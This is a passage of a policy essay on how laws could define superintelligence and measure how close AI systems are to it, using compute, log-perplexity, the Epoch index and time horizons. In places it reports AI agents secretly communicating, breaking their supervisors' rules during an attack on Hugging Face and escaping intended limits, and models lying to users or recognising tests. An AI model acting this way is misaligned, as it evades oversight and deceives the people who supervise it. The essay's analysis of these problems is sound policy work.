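A rule that mentions only "human" performance leaves a court to choose between an ordinary adult, a competent professional and the best person alive. The choice matters because most adults cannot read Japanese, prove a theorem or diagnose a rash. A chatbot with modest skill in each of these would beat the average person at all three, and at hundreds of other specialised tasks. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem in their lower levels by comparing a system only with adults who have the relevant skill.

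Google DeepMind's comparison group is precisely defined, but no regulator could assemble it, because that would require hiring tens of thousands of experts for ten years and denying them every tool invented since 2010. Historical records can sometimes substitute for the experiment. For example, the Navier–Stokes problem became a Millennium Prize Problem in 2000, and mathematicians had not solved it by 2010. But far fewer than ten thousand of them were working on it, and most tasks have no such record.

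Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that would be easier to test, under which a system is superintelligent if it does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. A regulator could give the same tasks to the system alone and to the system working with the group, then compare the results. Genewein and colleagues prefer their main definition, partly because the alternative sets an even higher bar and partly because it invites the mistaken conclusion that people would be obsolete. People would still have to decide which results were worth having. The more serious problem for a regulator is that a system would meet this definition too late. If a large group of experts can't improve on a system's work, they probably can't check much of it either, so strict rules should have applied much earlier.

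### The two tests in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Act has one test based on intelligence and another based on danger, and a system counts as superintelligent if it meets either. In the summary of 3 September, the intelligence test included systems that only "match" people across a broad range of tasks. That is close to the usual meaning of AGI, so the ban described in the summary, read literally, would also cover AGI.

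The summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified" to pass the test. Without this clause, a developer could disable a few abilities before an inspection and restore them afterwards. But the clause doesn't specify how easy the change must be. Connecting a model to new tools might take a skilled engineer an afternoon, while training it further might take several months and millions of dollars.

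The bill of 23 September defines superintelligence more narrowly. According to Stan, a system now has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. This excludes a system that merely equals people, but if "human" means the average adult, the threshold is still only just above AGI.

"Most" is also hard to apply, because the result depends on how the regulator counts. Suppose an official list contains 100 tasks from ten domains, with 30 tasks each from mathematics and programming and five from each of the other eight. A model that outperforms people on every mathematics and programming task, but on nothing else, would be ahead on 60% of the tasks but in only 20% of the domains. Since the test refers to domains *or* tasks, this model would arguably qualify. If the list had ten tasks from each domain instead, the same model would be ahead on 20% by either count and would not qualify.

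The danger test avoids these problems because it requires no comparison with people. It also comes closer to what worries the sponsors. Sanders described the danger to the Associated Press as a system that is smarter than people and "could act independently of human control" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

Nobody can safely test whether a system is able to disempower humanity, so a regulator would have to infer it from lesser abilities such as hacking, persuading people and designing pathogens. The answer would also depend on what the system has access to. The same model could fall short of the definition on an isolated computer and meet it with control of a bank account, a laboratory and thousands of other machines. The September summary also counted "undermining the U.S. government" as a way to disempower humanity, so a propaganda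 tool of ordinary intelligence might meet the definition.

This test could also come too late. Under the summary, a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but a system that can already disempower humanity might be able to prevent this. A ban therefore has to stop development earlier. Scher and colleagues accept this, and their draft treaty is meant to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. It does so by limiting the amount of computation used in training. The definition of superintelligence explains the treaty's purpose, but inspectors would never have to apply it.

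The Act's sponsors propose to intervene early in another way, by also banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the capacity to deceive people, to modify the system's own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

This list has drawn the sharpest criticism. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. The sponsors' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), gives this some support. It says that people have recently used AI to create new viruses, and that OpenAI's agents exchanged secret messages while breaking the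 company's restrictions. Scher and colleagues also report that current models tend to lie to their users, despite their developers' efforts. If "the capacity to deceive" has its ordinary meaning, few leading models would be legal under such a list.

Casar's statements come closest to a reply. He told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he welcomed the medical breakthroughs that AI could bring. Makers of simple or specialised systems can take reassurance from this, but the developer of a leading chatbot still can't tell whether the ban applies. In the announcement, Casar also said that some AI models are already "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and that Congress should ban such systems immediately. He may therefore intend the bill to cover some existing models. If so, the critics are right about the bill's reach, and the real disagreement, which the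 name "superintelligence" only confuses, is about whether those models are dangerous enough to ban.

### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

Six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The new term is now the federal government's preferred one in official documents and communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Trump had complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The order changed the name but not what it covers, so "Super Intelligence" includes systems as simple as spam filters. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*,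 2026).

Bello argues that using "superintelligence" as the new name for AI takes away a word that regulators need. Researchers already use it for a level of capability that current systems have not reached. Bengio, for example, describes it as being "smarter than humans across the board". If officials apply the word to every AI system, they can no longer use it to mark the point at which more capable systems need closer checks.

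This is a small problem in a statute, because Congress can define a term however it likes in a particular law, and an executive order cannot change that definition. Legislators could also avoid the word and use numbered levels, as biosafety rules do. The problem is greater in politics and diplomacy. A warning that a company is close to superintelligence will mean little to an official whose documents apply the term to every chatbot. Two governments could also sign a declaration on "superintelligence" while meaning different things by it. Washington has been urging its partners to adopt the new term, and Bello notes that the International Monetary Fund's steering committee chose a third one, "advanced intelligence technologies".

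Some supporters of the new name want to use it more narrowly. Hammond, in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, reserves it for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts "along multiple dimensions". FAI is the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy organisation in Washington. Hammond excludes chess engines and spam filters, and recommends that presidential administrations do the same for clarity. But he also thinks today's frontier models already qualify, so his definition cannot mark a threshold above them either, and he needs another term, "true Super Intelligence", for the more advanced systems that might follow.

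### Applying the definitions to four systems

To show how the definitions differ, the table applies each one to a chess engine, a leading model of December 2026, the group of agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and an imagined system that is better than any individual expert at everything. The Navier–Stokes group had about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

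| Definition | Chess engine | Leading model | 10,000 agents | Better than any expert at everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, level 5 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | No | No | Yes, if its lead is significant |
| Scher and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes, if its lead is substantial |
| Genewein and colleagues | No | No | No | Not necessarily |
| The Act, summary of 3 September | No | Probably | Probably | Yes |
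| The Act, bill of 23 September | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Executive order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hammond | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is a persistent agent |

The chess engine beats every human player, but only at chess. The executive order's definition is the only one that covers it.

The definitions differ most clearly when applied to the leading model, which fails the first four because its abilities are still too uneven. Its result on the Act's intelligence test depends on whom it is compared with, which the Act doesn't specify. The model would probably do better than ordinary adults at most tasks on most lists, but worse than the best specialist in each field at many of them. Leaving the comparison group unspecified is a serious defect in a criminal law, since people who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. US courts can strike down a criminal law if it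 is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

The imagined system shows the opposite problem, because Google DeepMind's definition might exclude it. The machine would be better than any single expert at everything, but a large team of experts could still do better over ten years. Nearly everyone who wants special rules for superintelligence would want them to cover such a machine. The high bar suits Genewein and colleagues' study of how AI might develop after AGI, but it would suit a regulator badly.

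### Is a group of agents one system?

The verdicts on the 10,000 agents depend on treating them as a single system. A regulator could equally test one agent at a time. The group would then get the same rating as one copy of its underlying model, even though a single copy might never have solved the problem.

Existing definitions conflict on whether a group of agents can count as one superintelligence. Bostrom's definition excludes companies and the scientific community, and might also exclude a large group of agents. Genewein and colleagues say that one superintelligence may consist of millions of instances (copies of an AI running at the same time). They set a high threshold partly so they don't have to distinguish individuals from groups.

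There are good reasons to count copies of a model together. Employees of a company have separate memories and interests and take years to train, whereas copies of a model can share everything they learn. Groups can also coordinate to do harm in ways that a test of one copy could not reveal. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules.

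But if groups count, the regulator has to decide how large a group to test. A model might fall below the threshold with ten agents and pass it with 10,000. The number an operator can afford will also rise. If the cost of running a fixed task keeps falling fourfold each year, the budget that pays for 10,000 agents today will pay for about ten million in five years (10,000 × 4⁵). A regulator could therefore approve a model after a thorough test, and the same budget could later run enough copies of that same model to form a far more capable system.

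Whether the imagined system passes Google DeepMind's test could also depend on how many copies its owner runs. One copy might lose to a large team of experts, but tens of thousands of copies, each better than any expert, would probably beat that team if they worked together well.

A regulator would also have to stop a company from claiming that its 10,000 agents are 10,000 separate systems, each below the threshold. The regulator could count all agents that are able to communicate as one system, whether or not their operator wants them to communicate. This would also give operators a reason to keep groups of agents separate. It would be a better rule than counting together only the agents that an operator assigns to the same goal, which would not have been enough in July, when the agents found ways to communicate that OpenAI had not intended.

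### What a usable definition has to fix

A law could, for example, treat a group of AI agents that can communicate with one another as superintelligent if, with the money and tools available to their operator, they can outperform small teams of leading specialists in at least nine out of ten fields on an official list. The numbers are illustrative, but each part of the rule specifies something that most current definitions leave open.

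This definition applies to a group of agents, up to the size its operator can afford to run. That size grows as prices fall, so an approval would have to expire after a year or so, or specify a maximum number of agents. The law would also have to cover customers who rent thousands of copies of someone else's model, because the developer may not know how they are using those copies.

The comparison group is a small team of specialists, which a regulator could hire. For example, five leading chemists could spend a month on the same problem as the AI. The rule also has to specify the team's tools, because the standard would rise with every new model if the team could use AI. The simplest solution is to allow ordinary software but no AI.

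Counting fields instead of individual tasks prevents a long list of mathematics problems from deciding the result. Requiring nine fields out of ten is also safer than requiring all of them. Under a definition that demands superiority at all cognitive tasks, one lasting weakness would exempt a system far ahead of people at everything else, and a developer could leave such a weakness in place on purpose. To make this harder, the regulator might publish the fields but keep the test questions secret.

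Test conditions can change the result as much as the wording of the definition can. According to Bello, researchers at Fudan University in China found in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba could copy themselves, and so had crossed a "red line". Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it. Models have become better at telling a test from ordinary use, and OpenAI calls its evaluations "a lower bound" on what a model can do. A rule should therefore state how much time, computing power and outside help testers may give a system, and whether they may switch off its safeguards. It could also put a figure on "easily modified", for instance by covering any change that costs less than 1% as much as the original training.

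Someone still has to decide whether a system has crossed the threshold, and developers have an interest in the answer. Anthropic's original threshold for chemical and biological weapons was a model that could "significantly help" certain groups to create and use them. In April 2026, as Bello recounts, the company acknowledged that its new model met this threshold "under a very literal reading", but said the model did not pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. It rewrote the threshold in May. Anthropic may have been right about the risk, since a badly worded threshold can catch a harmless model, but it was judging its own product by a rule it could change.

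An independent authority would have less reason to change the threshold for commercial reasons, though governments also change their rules. In 2025, the US government revoked an order that required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The authority would also need access to unreleased models. Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and Bello points out that the first system to cross the threshold will probably be one of these.

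## Can a measurement show how close a system is to the threshold?

A contest between an AI and teams of specialists could take months, so a regulator could not arrange one for every new model. It would need a quicker measurement to judge when a system was getting close to the threshold. The most widely discussed candidates are the amount of computation used in training, the model's skill at predicting text, its combined score on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and the length of the jobs it can finish.

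### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that it takes to train a model, written FLOP. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate it as

FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

where tokens are the words and fragments of words that the model reads during training. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per weight to make a prediction, then four more to work out how to adjust the weight. A model with 400 billion weights that reads 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

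Existing laws have thresholds on either side of that figure. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents, though the developer can argue that the model is an exception. California's Senate Bill 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later rounds of training as well as the first. The reporting order that the US government revoked in 2025 also used 10^26.

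Regulators like compute as a measure because developers can calculate it before training starts, when plans are still easy to change. Large training runs also need thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. This is one reason draft treaties on superintelligence cap compute.

But the same amount of computation buys more capability every year. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that training becomes about six times as efficient annually. If a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, an equally capable one will take

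10^26 / 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after one year

10^26 / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP after two years

Suppose training a model takes about ten times as much computation as the European threshold. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, developers could train an equally capable model below the threshold after about 15 months. If efficiency only triples each year, that would take 25 months. The AI Act lets the European Commission lower the threshold without new legislation. But to keep up with sixfold gains, the Commission would have to cut it sixfold every year, and the lower threshold would also cover much weaker models from developers who still use old methods.

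Some of the leading models of 2026 fall below the 10^26 operations in the Californian law's definition, if Anthropic counts operations in the same way as the law. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had assumed far higher figures, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic also seems to have expected training compute to grow faster. The programmer Willison (2025) reported that the company did not consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 10^26 FLOP model but said that future models would be much bigger.

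Developers can also deliberately stay under a compute threshold by training a large model and using its answers to teach a smaller one, which may gain much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation. A law would have to specify whether the large model's training counts towards the small one's total. Training compute also excludes the computation used to run a model afterwards, as when OpenAI ran some 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem.

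### Log-perplexity

Another approach is to measure what a model has learned from that computation. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers use log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of unseen text. The measure applies to the model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good results, which teaches it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

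Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words and notes the probability it gives to "chocolate" as the next token. The tester repeats this for every token in the text, takes the natural logarithm of each probability, averages the results and reverses the sign:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

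If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its log-perplexity is 0.77. Perplexity itself is e^L, here about 2.15, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. The average probability it gives to the right token is e^−L, or 46%. (This is a geometric average, in which the probabilities are multiplied together.)

OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own source code. The first, second and last columns below follow Cornelißen (2026), *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, and the other two are calculated from the scores.

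| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Under 0.80 | Under 2.23 | Over 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
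| None yet | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Small differences in log-perplexity compound over a long text. For a program of 100 tokens, lowering the log-perplexity from 0.99 to 0.76 makes the right text about ten billion (e^23) times as probable.

Pachocki relies on log-perplexity because models soon master any particular benchmark, whereas log-perplexity has stayed on the same scale since GPT-3.5, and drops in it have come before new abilities. Soon after OpenAI's staff switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, solutions to old mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027. He expects models in the range from 0.68 to 0.70 to gain more abilities that change the field, but he doesn't know which ones and says that perhaps nobody is testing for them yet.

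He therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". No developer would go below a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a stated milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning. The developers would then move on to the next limit. He does not propose a first limit or a starting date, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

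Such limits might be needed soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take OpenAI about five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one. The steeper line covers less than a year of models, so neither forecast deserves much confidence.

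The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve comes from how OpenAI took its measurements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the AI blog Don't Worry About the Vase, expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen data is small. The sample is also private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

Comparisons between companies are harder still, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same probability to a 1,000-character program, and the logarithms add up to −200. One model's tokenizer (the software that splits the text) produces 250 tokens, and the other's produces 200. Their log-perplexities are then 0.80 and 1.00, about the gap between OpenAI's current models and GPT-3.5, although they predict the program equally well. Dividing by characters instead of tokens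 gives both models the same score, 0.20. OpenAI also changed tokenizers when it introduced GPT-4o, and its graph may not correct for this.

A common test would also need common data. OpenAI's sample consists of code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did, which could make progress look faster than it is. This may matter less than it seems, because Ivanov reached much the same conclusions in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* when testing models with downloadable weights on web pages, code and a mixture of other texts.

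Nobody knows the lowest log-perplexity a model could reach, either. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would make errors. If the lowest possible score on OpenAI's data were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove only about a sixth. The score alone therefore can't show whether the step is a huge advance or a modest one.

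Once a limit was in force, developers would have a reason to make their models look less capable. In Ivanov's example, a model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any test containing a Z, because it gives that letter a probability of zero. More subtly, a developer could make all of a model's predictions less confident without changing which token it ranks as most likely. The developer could also leave some material out of pretraining and teach it after the official measurement.

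### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks test finished models, including whatever they learned after pretraining. But the best models soon get nearly everything right on any single benchmark, and their scores no longer show which is better. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the index drew on 37 benchmarks in spring 2026.

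The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its simplest form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula for the oversight games. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results at once. A model can therefore skip some of the benchmarks and still get a place on the scale, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a is 0.1, a model at 130 should score 12% on it, a model at 150 should score 50% and a model at 160 should score 73%.

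The units are arbitrary because Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score follows from those two. In the data behind Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-3.5 is at 119, the original GPT-4 at 126 and Gemini 3 Pro, the leader in November 2025, at 154. A year later, Epoch's newsletter reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly matched it.

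That is a rise of 20 points in a year, somewhat faster than the 16.6 points a year that Epoch had estimated for the frontier. The estimated rate had nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

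A regulator could write a threshold of, say, 180 into a rule, but would have trouble deciding whether a model had reached it. Epoch's 2025 estimate for Gemini 3 Pro had a margin of error from 151.5 to 158.4, which is about five months of progress at 16.6 points a year. Estimates can also change later. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while Epoch's November newsletter put it at 169. A rule with a threshold of 168 would have blocked the model only under the second estimate.

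Forecasts are even less reliable, because they depend on when progress is assumed to have sped up. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares the company's estimates of how much progress sped up around the time of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The score was rising by 28.8 points a year if the acceleration began with Claude Opus 4.5, and by 67.4 if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. Gaining another 14 points from Mythos Preview's score of about 161 would take about six months at the slower rate and two and a half at the faster one.

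The index is an average, so it hides uneven abilities. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where it was three points behind Fable.

High scores don't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on the index, on tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Developers can also inflate a score by training on material that resembles the tests. A rule that set a maximum score would instead give them an incentive to train models that do badly on the tests and well elsewhere.

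The formula also makes very capable systems hard to distinguish. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and the same value of a, a model at 174 should score 98.8% and a model at 190 should score 99.8%, a difference of one question in a hundred. A few ambiguous questions could hide that difference. Epoch would need much harder benchmarks to tell the two models apart, and people would have to write the questions and know the right answers.

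### METR's time horizons

METR measures how long a job a model can handle. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and have experts do them to see how long each one takes. Models then attempt the same tasks. The researchers fit a curve to the results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's time horizon and b is how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A horizon of 12 hours therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert 12 hours. The model may need only minutes. Half is a low standard for most jobs. If b were 1, the same model would succeed 80% of the time only at tasks of up to three hours.

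Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours. Cotra forecast that the leading model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. According to Cornelißen, it estimates the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would multiply horizons by ten each year.

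The 12-hour figure had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons have doubled every 3.6 months since February, the central estimate for December would be about 80 hours, or two working weeks, but the interval would run from about 36 to 450 hours. Cotra explains that the range is so wide because METR had few very long tasks, researchers had often guessed how long people would need for them, and the best models could already do nearly everything else in the test.

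METR has since added longer tasks, including more open-ended work on which models do worse, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. In another, models marked philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the results, as it can with most code, so a long time horizon on software tasks may be weak evidence of good judgement.

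*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The extrapolations converted scores on Epoch's index into hours, so part of the gap may come from the conversion rather than from METR's tests. Even so, a regulator who relied on such a conversion could be wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

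Longer tasks would help only up to a point. To time 20 one-month tasks with three experts each, METR would have to pay for 60 months of expert work, and models might master the tasks before the experts had finished. Expert time also cannot measure the difficulty of a problem that no expert has solved, because nobody knows how long an expert would take, so the Navier–Stokes proof cannot be placed on the scale. The time horizon is therefore least informative about the systems that a superintelligence rule is meant to cover.

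### Where OpenAI and Anthropic disagree

On 30 November, Don't Worry About the Vase called on Anthropic to publish its own log-perplexity figures or explain why they were a poor measure. Four days later, Kaplan did both. Anthropic's curve runs from the first Claude to the company's most capable internal model. Only its shape can be compared with OpenAI's, because the two companies used different data and units.

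Kaplan values pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) as a research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The objection is to making it the limit. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, yet all three had a log-perplexity between 0.902 and 0.904. The gains came mostly from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower log-perplexity, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

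Don't Worry About the Vase notes that, on OpenAI's own graph, log-perplexity hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Anyone who relied on that number alone would have concluded that OpenAI made little progress in the years when its models learned to reason.

Ivanov tried to work out how much a cap would slow things down. The analysis covered 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and estimated how their scores on Epoch's index depended on log-perplexity and release date. Among models with equal log-perplexity, newer ones gained 6.9 points a year. The best such models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so the share of progress that a cap would leave untouched is

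6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%

with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. A cap on log-perplexity might thus halve the speed of progress at most. Ivanov doesn't consider this a reason to reject the idea, since half speed may be better than full speed. But the figures describe a period without a cap. With one in place, developers would put more money into reinforcement learning, and progress at a fixed log-perplexity could speed up.

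This shift also worries Anthropic because a cap would encourage companies to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes these problems in its summary of Kaplan's argument. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train, then advance faster once they moved to the next limit.

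Kaplan would replace the single cap with three kinds of evidence: a score for the finished model, such as the Epoch index; a direct test of whether the model can evade the systems that monitor it; and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic had already published figures on the last of these in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. External auditors would work inside the company and check the numbers, including those for unreleased models.

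The two companies' positions are closer than they seem. Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and acknowledged that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. Both men would have developers wait until they can monitor their models better. They disagree about which measurement to rely on most, and Kaplan has the stronger evidence, because the cases of o3 and GPT-4.5 show that a cap on log-perplexity can stop the wrong model.

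Log-perplexity still has one advantage over a final score, which is that a developer can track it during pretraining and stop before the model is complete. The Epoch index can only measure a finished model, and testing that model can be dangerous. The July attack on Hugging Face happened during testing. A sensible arrangement would use a forecast from log-perplexity to decide how tightly to contain a model before its final training, and tests of the finished model to decide what happens next. A number that one company calculates for itself would also be a poor basis for a shared rule, because scores can differ between versions. Anthropic's version of the index gives o3 a score of 149, while Epoch's 2025 figures gave it about 147.

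### Finding the danger point on a scale

All four measures can show that one model is ahead of another, but none marks the point where danger or superintelligence begins. Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which log-perplexity. Pachocki's list matches abilities to scores only after the abilities have appeared, and he has no list for the next range.

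Distances on these scales are also hard to interpret. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no true interval scale, on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. On the Epoch index, a rise from 150 to 160 may be a larger or smaller advance in ability than a rise from 160 to 170. A regulator therefore can't tell from a score of 174 how close a system is to superintelligence.

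Even a scale with equal units would not show how close a system is to superintelligence unless we knew which score marked the threshold. A thermometer has equal units, but doctors had to examine people who were ill to learn that 38°C means a fever. AI developers can find thresholds for particular dangers in a similar way, by giving models with different scores the same test of, say, hacking skill and noting the score at which they start to pass. They cannot do this for superintelligence because there are no examples to test.

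There has been at least one serious attempt to mark the human level on the log-perplexity scale. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains a method by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, in which a judge reads a text and tries to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Each token gives the judge a little evidence. The average amount per token is the gap, d, between the model's log-perplexity and the lowest possible one for human writing. To become 100 times as confident that a machine wrote the text, an ideal judge needs about

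ln(100) / d

tokens. With a gap of 0.1, that is 46 tokens, or a couple of sentences. With a gap of 0.001, it is about 4,600, enough for a short scientific paper. A model that could write a whole paper without giving itself away could presumably do the work of a scientist.

Under the assumptions in Liu's essay, a model that could write convincing scientific papers would cost about 200 years of world economic output. Less than three years later, AI systems were settling famous open problems at a tiny fraction of that cost. The method overestimated what was needed because a machine can do a scientist's work without writing exactly as a scientist would, just as a chess engine can win without playing like a person. The method also depends on the lowest possible log-perplexity, which nobody knows.

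Human ability would be simpler to place on Epoch's index. Specialists could take the same benchmarks as the models, and Epoch could calculate a score for them. That score would show roughly where a model matches the average specialist across the fields tested, but not how far above that level superintelligence lies.

General measures are therefore better for deciding when to examine a model closely than for classifying it. A regulator could require a full set of tests for any model that, for example, scores five points higher than the last one tested or has a log-perplexity 0.03 lower. At recent rates, either would happen about every two to four months. If a change in any one measure triggered the tests, a developer would gain little by holding back a model's result on one of them, and the regulator would not have to know in advance where the danger begins. The tests would still have to measure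 specific abilities, most urgently those that might let a system improve its successors.

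## Should the trigger be AI that does AI research?

If AI takes over building better AI, capability could rise faster than governments can write rules. The European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. Many proposals therefore use a precursor, the ability to do AI research, as the trigger instead of superintelligence itself.

This ability also comes in degrees. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes three stages. At first, people design the experiments, write the code and judge the results, with some help from AI. Later, AI does most of this work while people supervise. Finally, AI designs, trains and tests its own successor without human involvement. Parekh reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for the final stage and thinks the industry is now in the middle one. Amodei likewise says that models can't yet build their successors without people but could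 become "capable of it in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A rule that applied only at the final stage might come too late, but applying it in the middle stage would affect AI companies' everyday work.

### How the feedback loop works

The loop starts when AI helps researchers find a better way to train or run models. The company can then run more AI researchers, or better ones, on the same chips, and they find the next improvement sooner. But the easiest improvements come first, so each new one takes more research than the last.

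Eth and Davidson (2025) compare these two forces in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought. They use a number, r, for the returns to research. It is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

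2^(1/r − 1)

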